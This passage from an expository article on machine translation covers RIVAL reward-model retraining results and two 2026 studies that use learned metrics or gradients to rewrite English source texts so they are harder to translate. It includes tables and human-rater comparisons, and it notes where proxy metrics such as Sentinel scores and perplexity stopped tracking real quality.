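| Original Qwen | 2.52 | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 2.97 | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
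| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first round of retraining helped considerably. After the second, the scores GPT-4o gave fell on all four criteria while CometKiwi's rose slightly, so a developer using CometKiwi as the held-out metric would have kept the worse model. Li and colleagues suggest that preferences alone don't constrain the translator enough.

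RIVAL therefore also trained the reward model to predict BLEU and tested this version on WMT data. For English–Chinese, three rounds raised BLEU from 31.50 to 39.39 and CometKiwi from 65.41 to 72.60. Without the BLEU prediction, CometKiwi rose almost as much, to 71.91, but BLEU fell to 30.14. CometKiwi is the only held-out metric in this comparison, because the reward included predicted BLEU. Plain imitation came close, with a BLEU of 38.77 and a CometKiwi of 71.39. Its main disadvantage was in language pairs outside the training data, such as English–German, where it lowered BLEU from 27.23 to 22.16, whereas RIVAL lowered it to 25.25.

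The evidence from people is indirect. Three raters who were not involved in the study scored some of the subtitles, and their average scores agreed well with GPT-4o's. However, GPT-4o also wrote the translations that RIVAL treats as the standard, and it was given them as references when judging, so it may have favoured output in its own style.

### Source texts optimised to be hard to translate

Some researchers use learned metrics as rewards for the opposite purpose, to lower the quality of translations. Test sets have become too easy for current systems, and a model that rewrites sentences to make them harder could provide new ones. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to rewrite English texts in this way. The main part of the reward for turning x into y is

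5 · [q(x) − q(y)], limited to the range from −2 to 2

where q is a measure on which lower scores indicate a harder text. Smaller rewards for grammar, similar meaning and similar length keep the model from simply writing nonsense.

The group compared two kinds of q. One, Sentinel, predicts difficulty from the source text alone. The other uses CometKiwi to score a system's Italian translation of the text. The table gives results on WMT 2025 texts, with CometKiwi averaged over two translation systems. RIX is a readability index that rises with the number of long words per sentence.

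| Texts | Sentinel | CometKiwi | RIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.56 | 0.63 | 3.51 |
| Rewritten without training | −1.62 | 0.64 | 7.36 |
| Trained on Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 | 21.60 |
| Trained on CometKiwi, two systems | −1.95 | 0.48 | 2.53 |

The sixfold rise in RIX may explain why the gain on Sentinel did not carry over to CometKiwi. Average word length and text length hardly changed, so the rise must come mainly from very long sentences. A model that sees only the source may rate these as difficult even if translation systems can handle them.

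Ten native German speakers rated German translations of the texts from the last row, although the training had used only Italian. Translation quality fell from 56.51 to 41.29 out of 100, while the English texts' grammar rating fell by less than 3 points and their naturalness rating by 7. The gain on CometKiwi therefore reflected a real drop in translation quality, at least for the system tested. The raters did not see the texts produced by training on Sentinel, so we don't know whether Sentinel's or CometKiwi's scores were accurate for those.

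The group obtained this result by using the model from step 2,000, when the most common word pair in the output occurred 30 times. By step 3,500, "high high" occurred 1,965 times, although the translation scores had mostly continued to improve. The researchers chose the earlier version by monitoring grammar, naturalness and repetition, which could not be judged from the translation scores.

A different search with Sentinel had more success on other metrics. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) replaced words one at a time, using Sentinel's gradients to find promising changes. Their stronger method then replaced more words to make the text fluent again, measured by perplexity. It turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Across five target languages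 and three translation systems, the average xCOMET score fell from 0.93 to 0.82, and MetricX scores also worsened.

Human raters saw a smaller effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of the translations fell from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. Their rating of the English texts' grammar fell much further, from 4.0 to 2.4, although perplexity had hardly changed. The second stage had optimised perplexity directly, so perplexity was no longer a reliable check on fluency.
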